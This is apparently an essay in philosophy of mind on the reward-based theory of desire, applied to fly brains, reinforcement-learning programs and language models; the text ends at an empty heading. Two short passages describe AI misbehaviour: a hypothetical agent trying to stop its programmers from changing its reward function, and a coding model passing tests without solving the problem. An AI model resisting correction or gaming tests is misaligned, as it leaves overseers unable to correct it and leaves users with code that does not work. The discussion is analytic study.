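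Experiments can also separate teaching from wanting. *Shared mushroom body circuits underlie visual and olfactory memories in Drosophila* reports that blocking the dopamine and serotonin neurons that flies needed for reward memory did not significantly affect their immediate choice of sugar.

The separation isn't complete, because dopamine also affects what flies do straight away. Mohammad, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons that inform Drosophila olfactory memory have distinct, acute functions*, found that activating the dopamine neurons involved in odour learning also attracts or repels flies immediately. This effect doesn't depend on the sensory neurons that flies need for odour memory, so the same burst seems to have a second receiver. The burst's directive content for that receiver might be "keep going" or "get away".

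That is closer to the direction of a desire, particularly in flies tracking vinegar, where dopamine helps sustain the pursuit while the fly turns and walks as it needs to. But the fly may be pursuing only more of the smell, since nobody has shown that this signal directs the fly towards eating.

According to the reward-based theory of desire, any desire would lie in whatever represents the sugar and makes the dopamine neurons fire, so the theory can be true even if the resulting burst is not itself a desire.

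## The reward-based theory of desire applied to the mushroom body

On the reward-based theory, a hungry fly's desire for sugar is a lasting feature of its brain, which is arranged so that any representation of sugar helps to set off reward learning. The desire is distinct from both the fly's walk towards octanol and the burst of dopamine when it eats. The philosophers who defend the theory write about people and other mammals. Nobody seems to have applied it to the mushroom body in print, so the conclusions about flies below are new, and these philosophers might not accept them.

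### Making something a reward

In 1988 Fred Dretske suggested that an animal's desires determine which events can drive its reward learning, but he did not offer a complete theory of desire. Timothy Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), argued that playing this role is all there is to being a desire. He defines having an intrinsic desire that p as using one's capacity to perceive or think that p to constitute p as a reward. Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), shorten this to constituting p as a reward.

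In the reward-based theory of desire, an event is a reward for an animal if representing the event tends to contribute to a signal that produces reinforcement learning. The animal doesn't have to earn the reward. Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back as his partner approaches. The partner smiles, and Juan's brain releases a learning signal that makes the same step more likely next time. According to the theory, Juan therefore desires the smile, or more likely his partner's approval, which the smile signifies.

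The theory covers only intrinsic desires, which are for things wanted for their own sake. Instrumental desires, such as wanting money for dance lessons, come from intrinsic desires combined with beliefs. The theory is also about standing desires, which people keep while asleep or thinking of something else. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, compares a standing desire to a light bulb, which is still there when the light is off. Representing the desired thing flips the switch, and the light coming on is the learning signal.

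Schroeder defines aversion separately from desire, because he doesn't think being averse to something is the same as desiring its absence. On his account, to be averse to p is to constitute p as a punishment, through a second learning system that runs alongside the one for reward. Aversion disposes people to feel anxiety or relief, rather than the joy or disappointment that come with desire.

### The argument from natural kinds

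People learn the word "desire" without hearing about reinforcement learning, so defining desire in terms of it needs an argument. The main argument treats desire as a natural kind, like gold. Tan explains in *Can machines have desires?* that atomic structure makes something gold because it explains gold's appearance and chemical behaviour, so something that only looked like gold wouldn't be gold.

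Schroeder uses the same method for desire, starting with the effects that people associate with desires, such as actions, pleasure and changes in attention, and looking for their common cause. Schroeder argues that in mammals this cause is the reward system, whose dopamine neurons lie in the midbrain, and concludes that desires are states of that system and that actions and feelings are only their usual effects.

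Some of the evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine neurons. In severe cases, patients can lose the ability to move voluntarily, and believing that it would be best to move doesn't restore it. Other evidence comes from an experiment in which Bao, Chan and Merzenich played a tone to rats and then stimulated their midbrain dopamine neurons. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised to process that tone better, but not when the researchers blocked its dopamine receptors. So the kind of learning the theory describes can change how an animal perceives things as well as what it does.

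Carolyn Morillo had earlier applied the same method to the same brain system and concluded that dopamine release is pleasure and that desires are episodes of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two findings that count against her view. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy sweet tastes. Schroeder can explain both findings because he holds that dopamine is only one normal cause of pleasure.

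But something that causes both action and pleasure needn't be desire. *In Praise of Desire*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' critical review of the later book, suggests that the dopamine system might only turn desires into action, or might contain just one kind of desire, while desires that come from judging what is best could arise elsewhere in the brain. The evidence from Parkinson's disease fits these suggestions as well as it fits the theory, since damage to a system that only turns desires into action would also stop people from acting on what they want.

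### Whether the fly qualifies

A fly desires sugar in Schroeder's sense only if its brain represents sugar and that representation helps produce a learning signal of the right kind.

The theory's requirements for a representation are modest. It must have content, belong to a perceptual or cognitive part of the brain and be able to send output to the reward system. For Schroeder, it must also be capable of misrepresenting the world. The fly's signals for sweetness seem to meet this standard, because they misrepresent the world when light activates the fly's sugar-sensing neurons. But they may represent something sweet rather than sugar. Das and colleagues mention a possible second representation, a group of brain neurons with a fructose receptor that may signal a meal's nutritional value to the dopamine neurons. Anyone who thinks that representing sugar requires being able to think of it in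 its absence will say that the fly hasn't met even the condition on representation.

There is better evidence that these signals drive learning. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons can replace sugar during training, and silencing PAM neurons prevents or weakens learning about sugars. But a well-fed fly normally learns nothing from sugar, so this learning depends on hunger. It seems simplest to say that the fly desires sugar only while it is hungry.

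Schroeder would probably describe the fly differently, because he thinks desires for food are instrumental and what people want for its own sake is to keep their blood sugar and other bodily levels near their set points. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a hungry child reaching for a bread roll wants more than this. The problem is worse for the fly, because an instrumental desire for sugar would require something like a belief that sugar restores the right level, and there is no evidence that flies have such beliefs.

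Whether the mushroom body learns in the way the theory requires depends on how strictly one defines reward learning. Pober describes the reward system as tracking both received and expected reward and learning from prediction errors. Flies that divide their choices between two smells seem to do this too, but the incentive circuit model learns without prediction errors. Since Schroeder leaves the exact nature of reward to mathematical theories of learning, a defender of the theory needn't insist on prediction errors.

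Supervised learning is a more serious possibility. If dopamine signals which response to a smell is correct, rather than how good the outcome was, then it isn't a reward signal, and the fly has no desires according to the reward-based theory. The best evidence against supervised learning comes from the experiments in which flies chose between two smells.

If dopamine is a reward signal, then on Schroeder's theory a hungry fly probably desires sugar, or at least something sweet. This holds even if the fly's memory records only that something good followed the smell, because on this theory the content of a desire comes from the representation that drives the learning, not from the memory that results. The fly can also be averse to shock, heat and bitter tastes separately if it has a different sensory signal for each, even though learning to avoid them depends on some of the same dopamine neurons.

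The fly is a clearer case of aversion than mammals were when Schroeder wrote. He could only suggest that serotonin neurons in the brainstem might be the mammalian punishment centre. Researchers have since traced much of the fly's punishment signal to the PPL1 cluster by switching neurons on or off.

The fly also shows how an animal could have a reward signal without a desire. When an expected shock doesn't follow a smell, PAM neurons help the fly unlearn its avoidance of that smell. If the wiring works as researchers propose, the smell itself activates these neurons, and nothing in the fly represents the absence of a shock. The fly would then learn from the shock's absence without having desired that absence.

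### Frog legs and Milky Ways

Pober thinks the theory identifies desire with the wrong part of the reward system. He imagines Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting. She tries them to be polite, loves them and orders them from then on. He also imagines Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later Homer buys one and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it much too sweet.

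The original theory implies that Marge desired frog legs all along and that Homer didn't desire the Milky Way, because the frog legs produced a positive learning signal and the chocolate didn't. A defender could say that Marge desired things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs were among them, and that Homer desired a certain taste and was wrong about where to find it. Pober accepts that this reply is coherent, but thinks it is more natural to say that Marge acquired a new desire and that Homer wanted the Milky Way.

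In Pober's revised theory, to desire p is to expect, through the reward system, that p will be rewarding, which isn't the same as believing it. Homer's watering mouth reflects what his reward system expects, which could differ from what he would say if asked. More exactly, a desire for p is the reward system's standing readiness to produce a learning signal in response to cues for p. For example, a monkey desires juice if its reward system responds to a light that signals juice.

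His main argument is about timing. A desire is supposed to get an animal to pursue something, so the desire has to be active before the animal gets that thing. The response to expected reward comes early enough, when the light goes on, but the response to received reward comes only once the juice is in the monkey's mouth.

Arpaly and Schroeder considered whether a prediction of reward could be a desire and rejected the idea, arguing that predictions, unlike desires, can be true or false. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as "it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow", but differ in what one should do if that content doesn't match the world. If it is cloudy, one should give up the belief, but someone with a weather machine could satisfy the desire by making it sunny. A prediction of reward can therefore be a desire if the animal uses it as one.

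This reply works less well for a fly. Its learned value for octanol makes it walk upwind, as a desire might, but extinction can counteract that value when sugar no longer follows the odor, much as evidence corrects a belief. The value seems both to guide action and to track whether the odor predicts sugar, which makes it more like one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations than a desire separate from belief.

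The timing argument is stronger, at least if a desire must be active when it causes an action. On the original theory, a fly's desire for sugar explains its walk toward octanol only through past learning, when sugar changed the fly's neural connections. The link from taste to dopamine is inactive during the walk. A defender can say that this is still an explanation, but we usually explain why someone is walking to the fridge by citing a desire that is active at the time.

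### Two places to look for the fly's desire

On the original theory, the fly's desire lies in the link from the neurons that detect sugar to the PAM neurons. This link exists before any training. On Pober's version, the desire lies instead in the pathway through which a cue for sugar reaches the dopamine neurons. If the cue is octanol, that pathway would run from the Kenyon cells through the output neurons and back to the dopamine neurons.

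Second-order conditioning can help us find this pathway, because it shows whether a learned smell can itself act as a reward. When Yamada and colleagues disabled the neuron SMP108, they impaired this kind of learning but not learning from sugar itself. Their experiment distinguishes between the two theories, although they weren't studying desire.

| Animal, when hungry | Original theory | Pober's revision |
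|---|---|---|
| A fly that has never met any cue for sugar | Desires sugar | Doesn't desire sugar |
| A fly trained with octanol and sugar | Desires sugar | Desires sugar if its brain links octanol to sugar in particular |
| The same fly with SMP108 disabled | Desires sugar | Has a weaker desire for sugar, or none |
| A trained larva, if larvae can't learn from learned smells | Desires sugar | Doesn't desire sugar |

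The condition in the second row matters because Pober requires a real connection in the brain between the cue and the thing it predicts. If octanol makes the fly expect something good but not sugar in particular, there is no such connection between octanol and sugar. So the revised theory, unlike the original, needs the kind of evidence that a devaluation test with two sugars could provide.

An experiment on rats shows what such evidence might look like. The rats learned to avoid a metal lever that came with an unpleasantly salty taste, but eagerly approached it after researchers deprived them of sodium. Das and colleagues suggest that a similar experiment in flies could be informative. If hungry, salt-deprived flies approached a smell that they had learned to avoid because of salt, a stored label of "bad" would not easily explain their behaviour. A salt-specific gate on behaviour could explain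 it only if the gate turned avoidance into approach, rather than just switching a response on or off.

The choice between the theories affects how we judge human addiction. Addictive drugs seem to make the reward system expect more reward than they deliver. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that addicts desire the drug less than their behaviour suggests and are therefore less blameworthy. On Pober's theory, the inflated expectation is part of the desire, so this excuse fails, although there may be others.

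### Reward from light alone

Flies can learn to approach octanol without any sugar when light activates their PAM dopamine neurons. On the original theory, this training involves no desire, because light rather than a representation makes the neurons fire. The flies may still desire sugar, since the link from taste to dopamine is intact, but that desire doesn't explain why they approach octanol.

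If the light activates the sugar-sensing neurons instead, the flies represent sugar that isn't there, and their desire for sugar helps to train them. The two kinds of flies could make the same choices in a maze, but the theory explains those choices differently.

Perhaps the first flies desire octanol itself. After training, the smell may activate dopamine neurons and so act as a reward. But according to the review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an intrinsic desire requires a representation that can keep producing reward signals even when it is no longer associated with other things. Researchers could test this by repeatedly presenting octanol without the light and checking whether it still rewarded the flies. If it didn't, the flies never desired octanol for its own sake, and they could not have wanted it for the sake of anything else.

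On Pober's theory, these flies expect a reward, but no particular one. Both theories therefore suggest that the flies are following a smell without wanting anything in the world, unless the smell turns out to be a lasting reward. This conclusion seems reasonable given how strange the training is.

Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, discusses the problem of where rewards come from, which helps explain why the case is strange. In machine learning, a researcher decides what counts as a reward. No one does this for an animal in nature, so its own brain has to treat a taste or a warm touch as good. Light on the PAM neurons skips that step, and the experimenter in effect decides what counts as a reward.

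### Water, sweetness and nutrition

A fly also has partly separate reward signals for sweetness and nutritional value, and another for water. The original theory seems to imply that the fly has a separate desire for each, provided its brain represents each one. Sucrose would satisfy two of these desires in a hungry fly, while arabinose, which is sweet but has no nutritional value for flies, would satisfy only one. "The fly desires sugar" would then be shorthand for its desires for sweetness and nutrition.

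People may be similar, since someone who enjoys a meal might want both the taste and the feeling of being full. But the fly's desire for sweetness may not be wholly intrinsic. Musso and colleagues found that flies learned less from sweet L-glucose after discovering that it provided no energy. If sweetness is rewarding partly because flies associate it with energy, it is partly a cue by Schroeder's standard. Arabinose complicates this, because experience with L-glucose didn't reduce what flies later learned from arabinose.

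Pober's theory would divide the fly's desires according to what its cues predict. If octanol predicted sweetness and nutrition together, and the fly never learned to tell them apart, it might have only one desire rather than the two it would have under the original theory. Researchers would have to find out what the smell evokes in the fly, not just which dopamine neurons the meal activates.

Alcohol is another awkward case. Das and colleagues describe work in which blocking a broad set of dopamine neurons didn't stop flies from learning about alcohol, although the flies needed these neurons to act on their later liking for its smell. Flies could still desire alcohol under the theory, because, as Tan points out, it requires a learning signal but not dopamine. A different chemical could provide that signal, as octopamine seems to do in crickets.

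### Learning without moving

The theories disagree about a hypothetical fly that can smell, taste and learn but can never move. When researchers put sugar in its mouth, its dopamine neurons fire and its connections change as usual. The original theory implies that the fly desires sugar. Pober's theory implies the same, provided that a smell comes to predict sugar in the right way. The simple action-based theory implies that the fly doesn't desire sugar, because it has no disposition to do anything.

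Tan defends the reward-based answer with Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that can't act but care about the weather. They delight in sunny days and fear storms, so it seems right to call sunshine a reward for them. But the example is persuasive largely because the Weather Watchers have feelings. If they had only the learning signal, it would be much less obvious that they want sunshine. The motionless fly may also have the learning signal without any feelings.

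If the paralysed fly's learning had prepared it to follow octanol as soon as it recovered, we might say that it had wanted sugar but been unable to move. If instead its output neurons had no connections to anything that could ever control movement, its learning would not prepare it to do anything. The reward-based theory treats these two flies alike, which suggests that the theory ignores something relevant.

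### Is the theory too generous?

Critics including Michael Bratman find it hard to accept that a creature could desire sunny days without being disposed to seek them or feel good about them. Defenders of the reward-based theory can reply either that ordinary ideas about desire don't limit what the correct theory can be, or that those ideas already treat desire as a natural kind, whose nature may turn out to be surprising.

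Tan also argues that pleasure isn't necessary for reward. In one experiment, heroin addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get 3.75 milligrams of morphine, a dose they rated as worthless in a separate study. They wouldn't do this for salt water. This is good evidence that people can be motivated without pleasure, but it supports action-based theories of desire at least as well as reward-based ones, since the evidence that the addicts wanted the morphine is that they pressed the lever so many times.

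Carruthers argues that pleasure can be unconscious, and gives the example of signals from the gut to the brain about sugar and fat. If he is right, a dopamine signal in the fly might come with pleasure even if the fly isn't conscious. But the reward-based theory doesn't need this additional claim.

The theory may also attribute desires to too many creatures. Headless cockroaches can learn to keep a leg raised to avoid shocks, and hardly anyone thinks they are averse to being shocked. Schroeder can exclude them because his theory requires the representation to be in a perceptual or cognitive part of the brain, but that requirement seems arbitrary if the theory is about how a system learns. A better reply is that the cockroach's nerve cord doesn't represent the shock at all, but then the theory needs a stricter account of representation, which might exclude the fly too. The theory may also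 attribute desires to some machines, which many people will count against it.

The theory is intuitively appealing partly because the best way to reward someone seems to be to give them something they want. The review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this is reward in the ordinary sense, where people deserve something or knowingly work for it. Reinforcement requires neither. The argument from common sense therefore gives little support to the claim that flies have desires, and the case must rest mainly on the argument from natural kinds.

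### A different kind of system

Even if the theory is right about mammals, the mushroom body might be a different kind of system. It has no cortex to supply its representations, and its dopamine neurons differ between compartments. Pober and Tan can reply that a reward system is defined by what it does, so it could consist of very different parts. The fly's dopamine neurons also respond to things other than reward, but this isn't decisive. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews cites a finding that 14% of midbrain dopamine neurons in mammals fire in response to unpleasant events.

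The harder problem is that the argument from natural kinds depends on the reward system being the common cause of what we associate with desire. Mice genetically engineered to lack dopamine starve unless people feed them or give them caffeine. Flies can apparently do much more without their PAM neurons. They still extend the proboscis to sugar when these neurons are silent, and blocking the dopamine and serotonin neurons needed for reward memory had no significant effect on their immediate choice of sugar. Other experiments show that dopamine helps flies track food odours, so the reward system influences what they seek. But it doesn't seem to cause all their seeking and eating in the way Schroeder's argument requires.

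These comparisons aren't quite fair, because the mice lacked dopamine throughout the brain, while the fly experiments targeted particular neurons. A fairer test would be to silence all the dopamine neurons that reach the fly's mushroom body, leave the others working, and check whether hungry flies still searched for food, worked to reach it and ate it. If they did so normally, their reward system would look more like a way of learning where food is than the source of their interest in it.

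## Do artificial reinforcement learners have desires?

If learning from reward in the right way is enough for desire, some fairly simple computer programs have desires. These programs are easier to examine than a fly because a programmer can read and change any value they store.

### Two programs compared with the fly

One of the simplest methods is Q-learning. The program gives each action in each situation a value, which is its estimate of the total reward that will follow. After every action, it adjusts that action's value by a fraction of this error:

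error = R + γQ(next) − Q(now)

Here R is the reward it has just received, Q(now) is the stored value of the action it has just taken, and Q(next) is the value of the best action in the new situation. As in the temporal-difference rule for smells, γ reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose a simulated rat has to turn left to reach a lever, and pressing the lever brings a reward of 1. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half the error. On the first run, the value of turning left stays at 0, but the value of pressing rises to 0.5. On the second run, turning left leads to the lever, where pressing is now worth 0.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, so the value of turning left rises to 0.225, although turning left has never itself brought a reward. As Butlin explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), a program that passes value back to earlier actions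 like this can come to prefer an action that brings no immediate reward over one that brings a small immediate reward.

An actor-critic program has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. Tan describes one that balances a pole on a cart by moving the cart forwards or backwards. If the critic's estimate for a movement is 0.6 and the reward is 1, the error is 0.4. With a learning rate of one half, the estimate rises to 0.8, which makes the actor more likely to choose that movement when the pole next leans the same way. In the more common version, the critic estimates the reward to expect from situations instead of actions, and the error that updates the critic also adjusts the actor directly.

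| Part of the program | Closest match in the fly | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The set of active Kenyon cells | The Kenyon cells identify a smell, but say little about where the fly is |
| Stored values | Connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons | The fly's values belong to smells, not actions |
| Reward | Signals from taste or pain neurons to dopamine neurons | The fly has several partly separate signals |
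| Error | The combined activity of dopamine neurons, perhaps | Researchers disagree about whether these neurons signal errors |
| Critic | The mushroom body | It may prolong some reward signals instead of subtracting predictions |
| Actor | The circuits that steer the fly | There is no good evidence that mushroom body dopamine trains them |

The actor is the part of the program that matches the fly least well. In the program, rewards shape what the actor does. The fly instead seems to use the mushroom body to learn which smells are good, and then approaches them using largely innate steering circuits. Flies can also learn which way to turn, but they don't seem to need the mushroom body for that.

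Both programs lack two things the fly has. Hunger determines whether the fly learns from sugar, but the programs give the same reward for food however much the simulated animal has eaten, unless the programmer adds something like hunger. Dopamine also affects the fly's movement immediately, while the error in the programs only changes stored numbers.

### Devaluing the food

The devaluation test is easy to run on programs. Suppose two simulated rats can each press one lever for food worth 1 or another for water worth 0.3, and always press the lever with the higher value. The first rat is model-free and stores only the value of each lever. The second is model-based and stores which outcome each lever produces and what each outcome is worth, then uses both to calculate the value of pressing each lever.

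The experimenter cuts the reward for food to 0 and gives both rats ten meals away from the levers. The first rat's value for the food lever stays at 1, because the program updates it only when the rat presses the lever. The second rat's estimate of what food is worth halves with each meal and ends at about 0.001. Both rats then return to the levers.

| Agent | Value of food lever at the start | After one press | After two presses | Behaviour |
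|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free, still learning | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Presses for food twice, then switches to water |
| Model-free, learning switched off | 1 | 1 | 1 | Keeps pressing for food |
| Model-based | About 0 | Not pressed | Not pressed | Presses for water from the start |

An actor-critic program would also start by pressing for food, since the meals don't change the actor's stored tendency to press.

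The model-based rat succeeds only because it has eaten the worthless food. Without those meals, its estimate would still be 1 and it would press the food lever too. Balleine's rats likewise had to eat the food while full before they worked less for it. So an animal that plans can still fail a devaluation test because it hasn't yet learned that the outcome is worth less.

A model-free program can also appear to pass the test. If its input includes whether it is hungry, and it has pressed the lever both when hungry and when full, it will have learned a separate value for pressing in each state. It will then stop pressing when full without storing anything about food. A fly that ignores the smell of octanol after a meal could be doing the same.

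Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* links the contrast between model-free and model-based systems to degrees of goal-directedness. A model-free system still shows preferences between states of the world, but only a model-based system, which weighs up outcomes, responds directly to what those states are worth. We can tell which kind a small program is by reading its code, but the label is less informative for a large neural network, because a network that learns by a model-free method could develop something that works like a model inside it.

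### Having a goal and having a desire

Butlin argues that learning by reinforcement can give a program goals, and that this makes it an agent. On this view, an agent must learn to produce its outputs partly because of what they make possible later. The Atari-playing program DQN is an agent because a move that scores nothing may lead to a position from which it can score. AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs, isn't an agent because its answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next.

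Butlin doesn't apply this standard to flies, and it is surprisingly hard to show from existing evidence that they meet it. In the standard odour experiment, nothing the fly does affects the shocks. In second-order conditioning, value passes back between smells rather than between actions. Flies do learn from the results of choosing between two smells, but Butlin excludes learners that only discover which of several options is most rewarding in a situation that never changes. The flies' task was slightly more complex than that, because rewards they didn't collect stayed available.

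Butlin also holds that whether something is an agent depends on its history. A reinforcement learner remains an agent after its programmers switch off learning, because its past learning still explains what it does. But a second program that learned to copy the first one's moves from examples isn't an agent, even if it makes the same moves in every situation. This distinction is reasonable if we want to explain why the moves are good, but it seems less important for predicting what either program will do next.

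These goals aren't yet desires. Butlin says the account doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed rather than habitual. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin adds that programs that use a model to search ahead can act for reasons. On that view, the model-based rat's reason for pressing is that pressing will bring water, which it values.

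Dung thinks this standard is too low. The brain also calculates the outcomes of possible movements when we reach for a cup, and we wouldn't call each of those calculations acting for a reason. Dung suggests that a system would act for reasons if it had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons and reject them, which hardly anyone would expect of a fly. *Agency as a functional kind*, a 2026 article in *Mind & Language*, takes an intermediate position, on which agency requires the ability to model the outcomes of different actions. This would exclude Q-learning but include the model-based rat.

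### A reward or only a number?

Tan argues that the pole-balancing program meets the conditions of the reward-based theory of desire. To show that the program has representations, Tan uses conditions from Shea's theory of content. The program keeps the pole upright whichever way it leans, feedback from the program's own actions has made this behaviour stable, and the program relies on internal numbers that track how well it is doing.

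Tan then argues that the number r functions as a reward, not just an input, because of how the program uses it. The error is r minus the expected reward, so the program becomes more likely to repeat movements that bring more reward than expected. If it subtracted r from the expected reward instead, a reward of 1 where it expected 0.6 would lower the estimate to 0.4, and the program would learn to avoid its best movements.

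This shows that r drives learning, but the theory also requires r to be about something. It is hard to say that the program desires an upright pole, because the rule that turns an upright pole into a reward of 1 usually belongs to the simulated environment, not to the learner. If a programmer reversed that rule, the program would start learning to drop the pole, although nothing inside it had changed. It would be odd if the reversal alone had changed its desire. We could say instead that the program desires high values of r, whatever produces them, but then its desire isn't about anything in the world.

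A reinforcement learning program is more like a fly trained by shining light on its PAM neurons than a fly trained with sugar. Neither the program nor the light-trained fly needs to represent anything as rewarding, whereas the sugar-trained fly's own brain links sweetness to dopamine.

A programmer could make the program more like the sugar-trained fly by giving it a camera and a component that recognises an upright pole and produces the reward. The program's representation of the pole would then drive its learning, and the reward-based theory would apply much more plausibly. Critics of the theory will say that moving a few lines of code across the boundary between the program and its environment can't create a desire. That seems right if the boundary only depends on how we draw the diagram, but less so if the component stays with the program and keeps working wherever the program is used.

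*Desire homuncularism* offers a different reason to doubt that such programs care about anything. It describes the goals of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as "thin", like a thermostat's, despite its very complex model of the game. On this view, a better model of the world wouldn't by itself make a program care about anything.

### Intention without planning

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a program can intend an outcome without planning. They compare how model-free agents choose actions to fast, intuitive thinking in people, and point out that we often treat habitual actions as intentional.

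Ashton and Franklin start from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, in which someone acts with the intention of bringing about X if they want X, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A program's reward for X could stand in for wanting it. In place of the belief, the program has a history in which the action led to X more often than the alternatives did. Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since the program can't predict what its action will lead to.

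Another test, from Duff, is whether the agent would regard the action as a failure if X didn't happen. A program with stored values has something like disappointment. If it expects a reward of 1 from pressing a lever and gets 0, the error is −1. But any missing reward worth 1, such as water, would produce the same error, so the error shows that a reward was missing but not which one. If the programmers have switched off learning, the program may not calculate an error at all.

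The comparison with human habits also has a weakness. Ashton and Franklin rely on work by Markus Schlosser, who requires the agent to have consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. A person who drives home out of habit once decided to go that way, but the program has never consciously formed an intention. Ashton and Franklin conclude that it may be possible to call a model-free agent intentional only when we consider it together with the environment in which it learned.

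### Wanting something other than the reward

An agent that plans can pursue something other than what gives it reward, a problem that model-free programs mostly avoid. Some AI safety researchers describe such an agent as having two parts. One plans, using the values it attaches to things in its model of the world. The other, usually following a crude rule, adjusts those values whenever the reward differs from what the agent expected.

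Suppose an agent eats cake at a party and gets an unexpected reward of 10. The rule has no information about which of the two caused the reward, so it adds 6 to the value of cake and 4 to the value of parties. The agent may now plan to go to parties without cake, although its reward function doesn't reward parties. It would probably unlearn this, but only if it went to parties without cake.

Such an agent would want the reward signal itself only if its model included that signal and learning had attached a high value to it. An agent that valued cake might even try to stop its programmers from changing the reward function, if it could foresee that the change would make it stop seeking cake.

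The two versions of the reward-based theory have different implications if the programmers secretly make cake a punishment. The original version implies that the agent no longer desires cake, because cake no longer produces a positive learning signal. Pober's revision ties desire to expected reward, so the agent would still desire cake until it ate some. The revision is more useful here because the agent's expectation of reward explains its next trip to the bakery.

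### Where the reward goes after training

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large amount of text. Developers then adjust it to give better answers, often with reinforcement learning (Goldstein and Levinstein, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2026). In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same question and another program scores them. If two answers score 0.9 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely, because it is above the average of 0.65, and the second less likely.

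This learning from reward normally stops once people are using the model. The model can still change its approach within a conversation in response to what the user writes, but it receives no reward and its connections don't change. A fly can learn from every meal until it dies, whereas a deployed language model is more like the imaginary fly that can no longer learn from reward but can still work out new routes to sugar.

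The program that scores a language model's answers and the procedure that changes its connections stay on the developer's computers. The copy that talks to users contains neither, so on the reward-based theory it seems to have no desires. A sleeping person still has a reward system, so comparing the deployed model to a sleeping person would not show that it has desires.

Strangely, the theory could then attribute desires to a model during training but not to a copy with identical connections and identical answers after training. Schroeder's supporters could accept this, or say that the desires belong to the whole training system and not to the model. The scoring program is often a neural network that represents features of an answer, so that larger system does have a representation that drives reward learning.

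Butlin's view of agency gives the opposite result because it depends on a system's history. In 2022 Butlin argued that a model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent, since its predictions during training don't affect its next input. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks with many steps, such as fixing a program, where each action does affect the next input. A model trained this way fits Butlin's account much better than the models of 2022 did, and it would remain an agent after deployment.

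### Nine standards and one model

Suppose a model trained this way is deployed to help people write software. It tests its code, finds errors and tries another approach when one fails. Whether it has a desire for the code to work depends on the theory of desire.

| Theory | Does the model desire that the code works? |
|---|---|
| Simple action-based | Yes, if it reliably tends to make code work |
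| Belief-involving | Probably, if it takes new steps when it learns that they would help |
| Function-based | Perhaps, but training may have selected for high scores and not for working code |
| Pleasure-based | No evidence that it does |
| Good-based | Only if working code appears good to it, which its saying so doesn't establish |
| Functionalist | Partly, since it has some of the usual roles of desire and lacks others |
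| Interpretationist | Yes, if its behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of working code in many situations |
| Reward-based | No, unless it is still learning from reward |
| Goal-directed | Yes, if it acts on what it expects to happen and on how much it values that result |

The function-based answer depends on how the developers scored the code. If they rewarded any code that passed a set of tests, the model has its tendencies because they produced code that passed. Such code usually works, but a model sometimes finds a way to pass a test without solving the problem. A function theorist could then say that the model has satisfied its desire, even though the user is disappointed.

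We could easily run the goal-directed test by telling the model, halfway through a task, that the user no longer needs the code. If the model stops without having to write useless code first, its behaviour depends on the outcome's present value. But that value came from the user's message. It is harder to show that the model itself values something, because we would need an outcome that it works for without anyone asking it to.

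For the pleasure-based theory, consciousness is only part of the problem. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin starts from the idea that pleasant and unpleasant experiences represent things as good or bad, and asks what a state needs to do that. A number that only raises or lowers the chance of an answer during training doesn't obviously represent anything as good or bad.

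### Goals written in plain language

Some systems store their goals as text that people can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes "language agents", which repeatedly call on a language model to pursue such goals. In the best-known example, 25 simulated characters live in a small town. Before each action, the software sends the language model a character's goals, memories and recent observations, and asks what the character should do. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and coordinated the event.

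*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides, compares Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's later work with a reply by Butlin. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most leading theories of mind, these characters plausibly have beliefs and desires. To avoid attributing minds to puppets, they exclude anything whose every movement we can explain by someone else's beliefs and desires about that movement. This does not exclude the characters, because no designer decided that one particular character should invite another.

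Butlin agrees that the characters are agents, and that having their goals written down brings them a step closer to desire than ordinary reinforcement learners, whose goals are only implicit in their rewards. But the man who turns on radios also has a state that guides his actions, and Butlin thinks real desires require more. According to the slides, Butlin adds two conditions. The system must use its goals in practical reasoning, which a language model may or may not have learned to do while learning to predict text. It must also acquire and revise its desires in ways that make them fit together, for example by giving up a desire that keeps frustrating the others. The characters fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals.

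The second condition may describe human desires better than desire in general. Evolution fixed the fly's liking for sweetness before it hatched, and a newborn baby hasn't revised its desires either. If we think a hungry baby wants milk, then a goal can count as a desire without having been revised. The first condition seems harder to give up, because a goal that a system can't use to decide what to do hardly counts as a desire.

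The dispute bears on whether such systems can be harmed. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* points out that many philosophers who base welfare on desire count only "genuine" desires, to exclude certain compulsions. A system could therefore have desires without having any that matter for its welfare.

### Tests on language models

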